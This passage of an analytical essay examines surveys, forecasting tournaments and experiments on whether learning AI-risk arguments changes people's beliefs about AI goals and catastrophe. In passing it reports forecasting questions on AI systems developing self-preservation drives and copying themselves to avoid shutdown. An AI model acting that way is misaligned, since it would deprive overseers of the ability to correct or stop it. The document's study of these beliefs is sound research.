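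The comparison is imperfect because many philosophers of religion grew up with their faith, whereas hardly anyone grows up with a view on the goals of a superintelligence. People who enter safety research because they are worried often got the worry from a book or blog post that sets out the arguments. In those cases, a little knowledge changed their minds, and the belief then led them to learn much more. The link a survey found between knowledge and belief would be real, but it would overstate how much the later reading contributed.

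### How safety researchers differ from other researchers

Surveys of safety researchers show that they differ from other researchers, but these surveys have worse nonresponse bias than the AI Impacts surveys.

*"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports answers from 44 of about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI at organisations including OpenAI, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Bensinger worked. One question, which relates unusually closely to AI's goals, was how likely the future is to be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30% and the mean about 40%.

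The closest question in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues was about extinction or similar disempowerment caused by an inability to control AI, and the median answer was 10%. The wording explains some of this gap, since even if nobody died, the future could be drastically less valuable than it might have been. One of Bensinger's respondents pointed out that such a future could still be far better than the present. Both questions combine claim (c), misalignment by default, with a judgment about how bad the result would be. Neither shows whether respondents think intelligence improves an AI's goals.

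Even if worry about AI influences who enters the field, many people in it are only moderately worried. The answers ranged from 2% to 96%, whereas we would expect near-unanimity if people entered only when they were already convinced of disaster. Bensinger predicted in 2017 that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would give more than a 10% chance to a permanent and drastic loss of value caused by unsolved technical safety problems. In 2021, only 11 of the 19 respondents who fitted that description (58%) gave a similar claim more than a 10% chance.

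*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) describes a larger group of about 125 alignment researchers. Most did not think alignment research was on track to solve the problem, and roughly two-thirds seemed to support pausing or slowing AI development. By comparison, 35% of AI researchers in general favoured slower progress in 2023, though the questions were different.

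Berg and colleagues recruited nearly all of their respondents through a post on LessWrong, a forum where people have discussed AI risk for years. For each eligible respondent, they donated $40 to AI safety organisations. This incentive appeals mainly to people who already think the cause is important, whereas the $50 that AI Impacts offered would appeal to almost anyone. An alignment researcher who had become sceptical of the field would have been less likely to see the post, and less likely to respond if they did.

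The respondents also took personality tests, and scored higher than the general population on neuroticism, a tendency to feel negative emotions such as anxiety. Berg and colleagues suggest that this may be part of what draws people to AI safety. If so, temperament could produce some of the link between knowing the literature and fearing AI, because anxious people would both read more about the danger and rate it higher. However, the respondents also scored higher on openness, conscientiousness and extraversion. They were compared with the public rather than with other scientists, so the data can't show whether anxious computer scientists are more likely than calm ones to choose safety research.

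Temperament should affect the divergence belief less than it affects beliefs about risk. An anxious person may give a higher probability of catastrophe, but it's harder to see why anxiety would affect whether someone thinks intelligence improves a machine's goals. In Field's survey, the safety researchers differed from other respondents much more in how dangerous they thought AI was than in what they expected of its goals. We would see this pattern if they had entered the field because they were worried, and reading its literature had then changed their other opinions only modestly. The group had only seven or eight people, so this is weak evidence at most.

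Researchers could test whether the worry or the study came first by surveying people admitted to a safety fellowship and applicants who narrowly missed a place, both before the fellowship starts and a year later. If the two groups began with the same beliefs and only the fellows' beliefs changed, the fellowship would be the likely cause.

### Who pays

An engineer with shares in an AI company could lose a lot of money if governments decided that AI was too dangerous to develop quickly. That gives the engineer a reason, conscious or not, to play down the danger. Engineers with no money at stake could do the same, because few people like to think that their life's work may harm their children.

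But working in industry could also make people more worried. Staff at leading companies may use new models months before the public does, and they see the failures that developers fix before release. Companies can also have a commercial reason to encourage worry, since warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power. For many people in industry, the job may make no difference. Someone who improves film recommendations at a streaming service has no financial stake in what goals a superintelligence would have.

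Some companies also attract people who are already worried. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic built itself around the fear that AI could end humanity, and is now a public company worth $1 trillion that is losing some of its early allies in the safety movement. So its staff may be unusually worried about AI and also have a strong financial interest in its success. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, leads the workforce through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks, which have established "a constellation of beliefs". If Anthropic's staff share a view of AI's goals, they might have brought it with them, learned it from the models they work on, or picked it up from Amodei.

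The largest comparison between industry and academia shows almost no difference in risk beliefs. Respondents to the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues estimated the probabilities of different long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The table gives their median estimates.

| Long-run effect on humanity | Industry | Academia |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 12.75% | 10% |
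| On balance good | 30% | 25% |
| Neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% |

Industry researchers were slightly more hopeful about good outcomes and no less worried about bad ones. On the direct questions about extinction, the median answer in both groups was 5%. But medians can hide differences at the extremes, and people tend to give round numbers, so a modest difference between the groups might not show up.

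People in industry were also only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, the largest gap Grace and colleagues found between the two groups. The industry researchers who didn't respond could have been less worried than those who did, or more worried but wary of saying so. "Industry" is also a broad category that includes both someone training the most advanced models and someone detecting faulty parts in a factory, though their incentives have little in common.

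Field's results point slightly towards industry being more relaxed. On a five-point scale, industry respondents gave the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks an average of 3.57, and academics gave it 3.27. With about 14 people from industry and 57 academics, the standard error of this 0.30-point gap is:

1.19 × √(1/14 + 1/57) ≈ 0.36

The standard deviation of the ratings is 1.19. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about -0.4 to 1.0, so the survey is compatible with industry people being clearly more dismissive of the risks or somewhat less dismissive. A survey would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.30.

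The statements most directly about AI's goals are no more conclusive. Industry respondents agreed a little more that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own (3.50 against 3.09), but this difference is also within sampling error. The two groups agreed almost equally that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI (3.36 and 3.35). Industry respondents were slightly less confident that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, though they should have been more confident if money made people play down every danger.

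Anthropic has compared its own staff with the public. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, October 2026) reported that 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff and 5% of US workers expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. The samples included 1,334 staff and 10,980 US adults, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean-language summary of the research.

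These questions are about what AI will be able to do, not its values. Someone who expects AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 could believe that such a system would be wise and kind, or that its intelligence would have no effect on its goals. The result is still relevant because people who expect very capable AI soon have more reason to think about its goals.

The comparison also doesn't show that working at Anthropic raises expectations. People who expect rapid progress are more likely to apply for a job there, and once hired, they use AI more intensively than most people. Employees also differ from the average American in education and technical knowledge. According to the Korean summary, the researchers attribute the gap to different experiences of AI's capabilities rather than different theories of the labour market. Their evidence is that in both groups, people who expected AI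 to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, to a similar degree. Comparing Anthropic employees with software engineers at companies that don't develop AI would show how much of the gap comes from technical work in general.

Following people as they change jobs would be more informative. If researchers became less worried about AI after moving from a university to a company, and more worried after moving back, their employer would be a plausible cause. If their views stayed the same, differences in opinion between companies would more likely come from who they hire.

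### What a study should adjust for

Researchers usually deal with rival explanations by adjusting for other variables, which means comparing people who are alike on those variables. This helps when a variable influences both knowledge and belief, but it can distort the comparison when the variable is a result of them.

| Variable | Adjust for it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, country and schooling | Yes | They mostly come first and could influence both knowledge and belief |
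| General knowledge | Yes | People who know more about everything tend to know more about AI, and may hold different views for other reasons |
| Temperament | Yes, ideally measured early | Anxious people may read more about the risks and also fear them more |
| Fear of AI | No | The divergence belief may be what causes the fear |
| Working in safety research | Usually not | People may choose this career because of what they know and believe |
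| Employer | Only if the choice of job had nothing to do with beliefs about AI | A job can influence knowledge and belief, but beliefs can also influence the choice of job |

Career choice is the easiest of these factors to handle wrongly, because adjusting for it seems sensible but can create a link between knowledge and belief where none exists. In the earlier example of 4,000 researchers, knowledge and belief are unrelated. If 20% of those with both go into safety research, compared with 5% of everyone else, then 80% of the knowledgeable safety researchers will hold the belief, compared with 50% of the other safety researchers. Outside safety research, the figures will be 46% and 50%. A study that compared people within each career would therefore find a positive link among safety researchers and a negative one among everyone else. Leaving safety researchers out of a survey like Field's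 is still a useful check, because the distortion among everyone else is small when few people enter safety research, but it shouldn't replace the analysis of the full sample.

Technical knowledge may lead people to read the safety arguments, which may then persuade them. A study of the total effect of technical knowledge should count that persuasion as part of the effect, so it should not adjust for knowledge of the safety literature. If the question is whether technical knowledge makes a difference by itself, the study should adjust for what people have read, and it also needs to measure whatever led some of them to read it.

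A survey of working researchers can at least include questions about when they first formed a view of AI's goals, what they had read by then, and why they took their current job. People's memories of their motives are unreliable, so it would be better to follow computing students from their first year into their careers, testing their knowledge and beliefs every year.

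## Does learning the arguments change what people believe?

If knowing the arguments leads people to believe that AI capability and AI goals diverge, teaching the arguments should make that belief more common. Researchers can test this more directly than by looking for a correlation, because they can control who gets taught. If they randomly assign some people to read a text, readers and non-readers should otherwise be alike, so a later difference in their beliefs is probably due to the text. Surveying the same people before and after a talk shows how much their beliefs changed, but not why. A long debate can show whether people still disagree once they understand each other.

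Researchers have used all three methods to study what people believe about AI, but have mostly measured beliefs about its risks. Field's reading experiment included statements about AI's goals, but it was too small to detect anything except a large effect.

### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026, about 180 people went to a talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, president of MIRI and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then raised questions and counterarguments for 35 minutes before the audience joined in. Soares and Kestin report the results of anonymous audience surveys in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

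Eighty-nine people completed a survey before and after the event. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

That makes the change look bigger than it was. Fifty-four people gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher answer the second time, and six gave a lower one. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Because the ranges are so wide, a few people moving from one to the next can shift the median by 20 points.

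How much people changed depended on how much they said they had already heard or read about the subject. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing.

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | No change | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
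| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | -4 |

Familiarity had no significant correlation with people's first answers. After the event, people who knew more gave lower estimates (a correlation of -0.25), so the newcomers had overtaken the experts rather than caught up with them. This is hard to explain by saying that the experts had already absorbed the arguments and the talk had nothing to add. If absorbing the arguments makes people more worried, the experts should have arrived more worried than the newcomers.

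The explanation could still hold if the audience was self-selected. Someone who knows little about AI risk but attends an evening talk on a book with that title is probably more worried than most newcomers, whereas an expert might come to argue. The newcomers' initial level of worry would then be unusually high, which would hide a difference between newcomers and experts outside the audience. It's also possible that the experts already knew both the arguments and the objections and had settled on a view. That would explain why their views hardly changed, but it wouldn't show that knowledge makes people more worried.

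Regression to the mean is a less plausible explanation. People who give an extreme answer once tend to give a less extreme one the next time, because chance contributed to the first. But if a passing mood had brought unusually worried people to the talk, they should have become less worried afterwards. People's first answers also didn't predict who would change. Nine of the 15 people who knew a little changed their answers, all upward. If each change had been equally likely to go up or down, the chance of all nine going up would be 1 in 512.

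The result for experts is much weaker, since only two of the ten moved. Even if each expert had been as likely to move up as someone who had heard "a great deal", there would have been about an 8% chance that none would move up.

Social pressure is harder to rule out. People answered the second survey shortly after hearing a speaker argue that the danger was extreme, and may have felt they ought to give a higher number. The question about prior familiarity also came only after the event. Someone impressed by the talk might have decided they had known only "a little" before, while someone who disagreed might have been more inclined to claim expertise. This could produce some of the pattern in the table even if real familiarity made no difference. Another 40 people completed only the first survey, and if they left because they were unimpressed, the results exaggerate the talk's effect.

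Kestin and Soares had no control group and did not survey people again later. A control group that heard an unrelated talk would have shown how much people's answers change just from answering twice. Without a later survey, we don't know whether the change lasted.

The survey measured only the risk belief, but Kestin asked Soares whether language models might be easier to align because they learn from human data and may be better at interpreting human values, an idea close to alignment by default. Kestin and Soares suggest that this point may have resonated with the experts. However, interpreting human values is moral competence, which is distinct from moral motivation.

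### Eight weeks of argument

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gave people much longer to change their minds, in a four-month tournament where specialists and "superforecasters" (generalists with strong forecasting records) discussed threats to humanity. The median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group persuaded the other much, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. The researchers suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and had little fear of being proved wrong about events so far in the future.

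Some critics thought the superforecasters hadn't had time to take in the arguments for AI risk. FRI therefore recruited 22 people for a longer exchange in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Eleven were sceptics, including nine superforecasters, and the other 11 were concerned safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI.

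The sceptics read a series of essays on why AI might make this the most important century in history, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk experts. Everyone debated online, and every two weeks they had a video call with someone from the other side in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

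The median sceptic's estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The concerned estimate was still about 170 times the sceptical one, down from 250 times at the start.

The debate contributed little to even this small convergence. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them credited growing government and public interest in AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who had made a typing error. Limited movement is common when opponents work together. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had joined such projects reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none, and 41% thought the matter was more complicated.

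The sceptics seemed to understand the arguments they rejected. In a final survey, participants listed the best arguments for both sides, and each side's account of the other's case mostly matched what the other side had written. Sceptics could explain instrumental convergence and why alignment might be hard, but still thought the risk was tiny. This exercise came closer to testing knowledge of the safety literature than anything in Field's survey, although nobody marked the answers.

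But FRI chose the sceptics from people who, in the 2022 tournament, had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction. Anyone the arguments had already persuaded wouldn't have qualified. The project therefore shows that people can understand the arguments and remain unconvinced, but not how often that happens.

### What they still disagreed about

The two sides agreed about how capable AI would become. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant areas, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about how soon AI would be far ahead of humans in everything, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond to the danger. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, which is close to claim (c), misalignment by default.

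The sceptics' comments about goals differed. One thought AI was just as likely to become benevolent as malevolent, which is compatible with the divergence belief because it leaves an AI's goals an open question. Another expected a superintelligence to be "neutral or human-positive", partly because of its "inherent qualities", which sounds more like a denial of the belief. A concerned participant, by contrast, described preserving human civilisation as a "very narrow and delicate target" that an AI would almost certainly miss unless someone aimed it there.

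The main forecasts were about catastrophe, so they don't show whether eight weeks of debate changed anyone's view of AI's goals. Their 2100 deadline also matters a great deal. When participants considered the next thousand years and a wider range of terrible outcomes, the median forecast was 30% among sceptics and 40% in the concerned group. The median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045.

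Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics generally distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, but would change their estimates if they saw an AI behave dangerously. Yet the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant would shrink by only about 5%, on average, if they learned by 2030 whether evaluators had found that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. *Why They Disagree*, an analysis of debates on Lex Fridman's podcast, also traces disagreement about existential risk to beliefs about cause and effect rather than to moral values.

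### Later rounds

FRI doesn't appear to have repeated the debate with the same people. Its later studies are mostly surveys, and they suggest that events may change forecasters' minds more than arguments do.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (FRI, 2026) compares forecasts of AI's impact by 2040 that the same people made nine months apart. The forecasts used a ten-point scale on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The gap between the two groups roughly halved without any organised debate. However, the scale measures how much AI will change the world, so an AI that treats people well could score as highly as one that kills them.

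Superforecasters had good reason to revise their expectations. In the 2022 tournament, they gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that AI later made on four benchmarks, while specialists gave it 24.6%, according to FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. But across all the questions with known answers, participants' accuracy was unrelated to their estimates of long-run risk, so their records don't show which side's view of the risk is more reliable.

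*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers FRI's survey of May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progressed rapidly by 2030, and a 2% chance if progress was slow. Superforecasters gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause a smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, while experts gave 62%. Forecasters most often expected such disasters to come from errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, neither of which requires an AI with bad goals.

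### Headlines and warnings

Random assignment gives firmer evidence that a text changes beliefs. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. One group saw five headlines with opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups saw headlines about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group saw none.

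The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such catastrophes by 0.28 and 0.25 points in the two experiments that used a five-point scale. On a ten-point scale, the increase was 0.31 points, which was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. These ratings are all beliefs about risk. Hoes and Gilardi measured them only once, so the results don't show whether the effect lasted.

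Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) used longer texts in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mainly to test whether describing AI as if it were human would change how Americans saw it. In neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems, the choice of language had little or no effect. A separate group read a "Doomsday" packet of articles about catastrophic risks, and their views changed substantially.

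Hou and colleagues asked about losing control of AI, including whether humans might become unable to turn off very advanced systems. They also asked about jobs, safety testing, responsibility for harm and AI's overall effect on society. None of these questions measured the divergence belief. Participants read the articles and answered the questions in the same session.

A message may change people's beliefs without moving them to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme for mobilising them, while jobs and children were the most effective. The test didn't measure whether people thought the messages were true. Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public.

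### Readings, conversations and courses

Machine-learning researchers seem to dislike some of the texts that set out the case most fully. In a 2022 pilot study, Gates and Collin Burns asked 28 researchers how much they liked, agreed with and learned from eight introductions to AI safety. The favourite was Jacob Steinhardt's *More Is Different for AI*, and Ajeya Cotra's *Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* and Joe Carlsmith's talk on power-seeking AI came last. The researchers often disliked philosophical approaches and wanted empirical evidence, much like FRI's sceptics.

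Researchers agreed least with Cotra's essay, which is about (c), and Carlsmith's talk, which is about risk from AI that seeks power. One commenter pointed out that Steinhardt's posts spend little time on AI risk, so researchers may have liked them because they contained less to dispute. Gates and Burns didn't measure the researchers' beliefs before the reading or any lasting change afterward, so agreement with a text doesn't show that it changed anyone's mind.

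Gates has better evidence from the 97 interviews about how long any change lasts. Five or six months afterwards, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Gates reports in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* that 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new in their work. The question didn't specify which beliefs had changed or in which direction, so a researcher who had become more sceptical of the arguments could also have answered yes. There was no control group, and people may have wanted to be polite to someone they had enjoyed talking to.

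University courses last much longer than a talk, but evaluations of them rarely include questions about AI's goals. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) reports surveys of students' confidence from the first and thirteenth weeks of a course. The paper acknowledges that, without a control group, the results aren't evidence that the course caused any change.

*The World of AI* (2025) describes a course for first-year engineers and compares their answers to a survey at the start with marks for their final presentations. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore come from the change of measure. A survey at the end included a question on how effectively the course had helped students overcome fears of losing jobs to AI, wording that presupposes it had helped.

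Courses on AI safety would be more relevant. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* used survey data from one such course, AGI Safety Fundamentals, but its aim was to find out what stops people from becoming safety researchers. Choosing among suitable applicants by lottery would allow a fairer comparison between students and applicants who missed a place.

### Persuasion is not learning

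A person has learned an argument when they can state it, follow its steps and explain what would count against it. Persuasion is a change in belief, whatever caused it. FRI's sceptics learned the arguments for AI risk without accepting the conclusion, while Hoes and Gilardi's participants became more worried after reading headlines too short to contain much argument.

A one-sided text can change people's opinions whether or not it's sound. A well-written essay claiming that intelligence always brings kindness might move readers as far as Soares's talk did, but in the opposite direction. Who people think they're talking to can also matter. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, people who thought they were debating an AI moved closer to their opponent's position than those who thought they were debating a human, although this was only a correlation. Facts can matter too. *Dialogues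 with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found that evidence-based conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracies even when people thought the AI was human.

Hou and colleagues tested comprehension and excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine questions right. The test shows that the remaining participants had read their articles, but not that understanding them caused the change. The exclusions also removed 19% of the people who read about language models in plain, non-human terms, but only 3% of those who read the Doomsday packet. Excluding people after random assignment can make groups less alike, because the readers left in one group may be more careful than those left in another.

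A better experiment would keep everyone and randomly assign them to read one of four texts of equal length:

- a case that greater intelligence does not by itself improve an AI's goals
- a case that it does, including Railton's argument and the one from moral realism
- a balanced text with both cases and the best replies to each
- an article on an unrelated subject

Everyone would then take a test on what the arguments are, which they could pass without accepting any of them. They would also answer a question about whether AI capability and AI goals diverge, then answer it again some weeks later.

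If the one-sided texts shifted people's views in opposite directions and the balanced text barely changed them, people would probably be following whichever case they had read. If more people held the divergence belief after reading the balanced text, and the change lasted, that would be better evidence that understanding the arguments leads to the belief. People from both sides would need to approve the balanced text first, since a slight bias in it could produce the same result.

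Even then, the researchers couldn't just compare readers with high and low test scores, because good readers may differ from poor ones in many other ways. They could instead give a random half of the balanced group extra teaching, with corrections and a second attempt at the questions. Then:

effect of understanding = difference in belief ÷ difference in understanding

Suppose that 80% of people given extra teaching understand the arguments and 56% hold the divergence belief, while both figures are 50% for everyone else. Dividing the 6-point difference in belief by the 30-point difference in understanding gives an effect of 0.2. Among people who understood the arguments only because of the extra teaching, understanding would have raised the share who hold the belief by 20 percentage points. This assumes that the teaching affects belief only by improving understanding, which would be false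 if the teacher revealed an opinion.

The researchers would need nearly 1,100 people in each half of the balanced group, or nearly 2,200 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting that six-point difference in belief. Hoes and Gilardi recruited about five times that total for their experiments on headlines.
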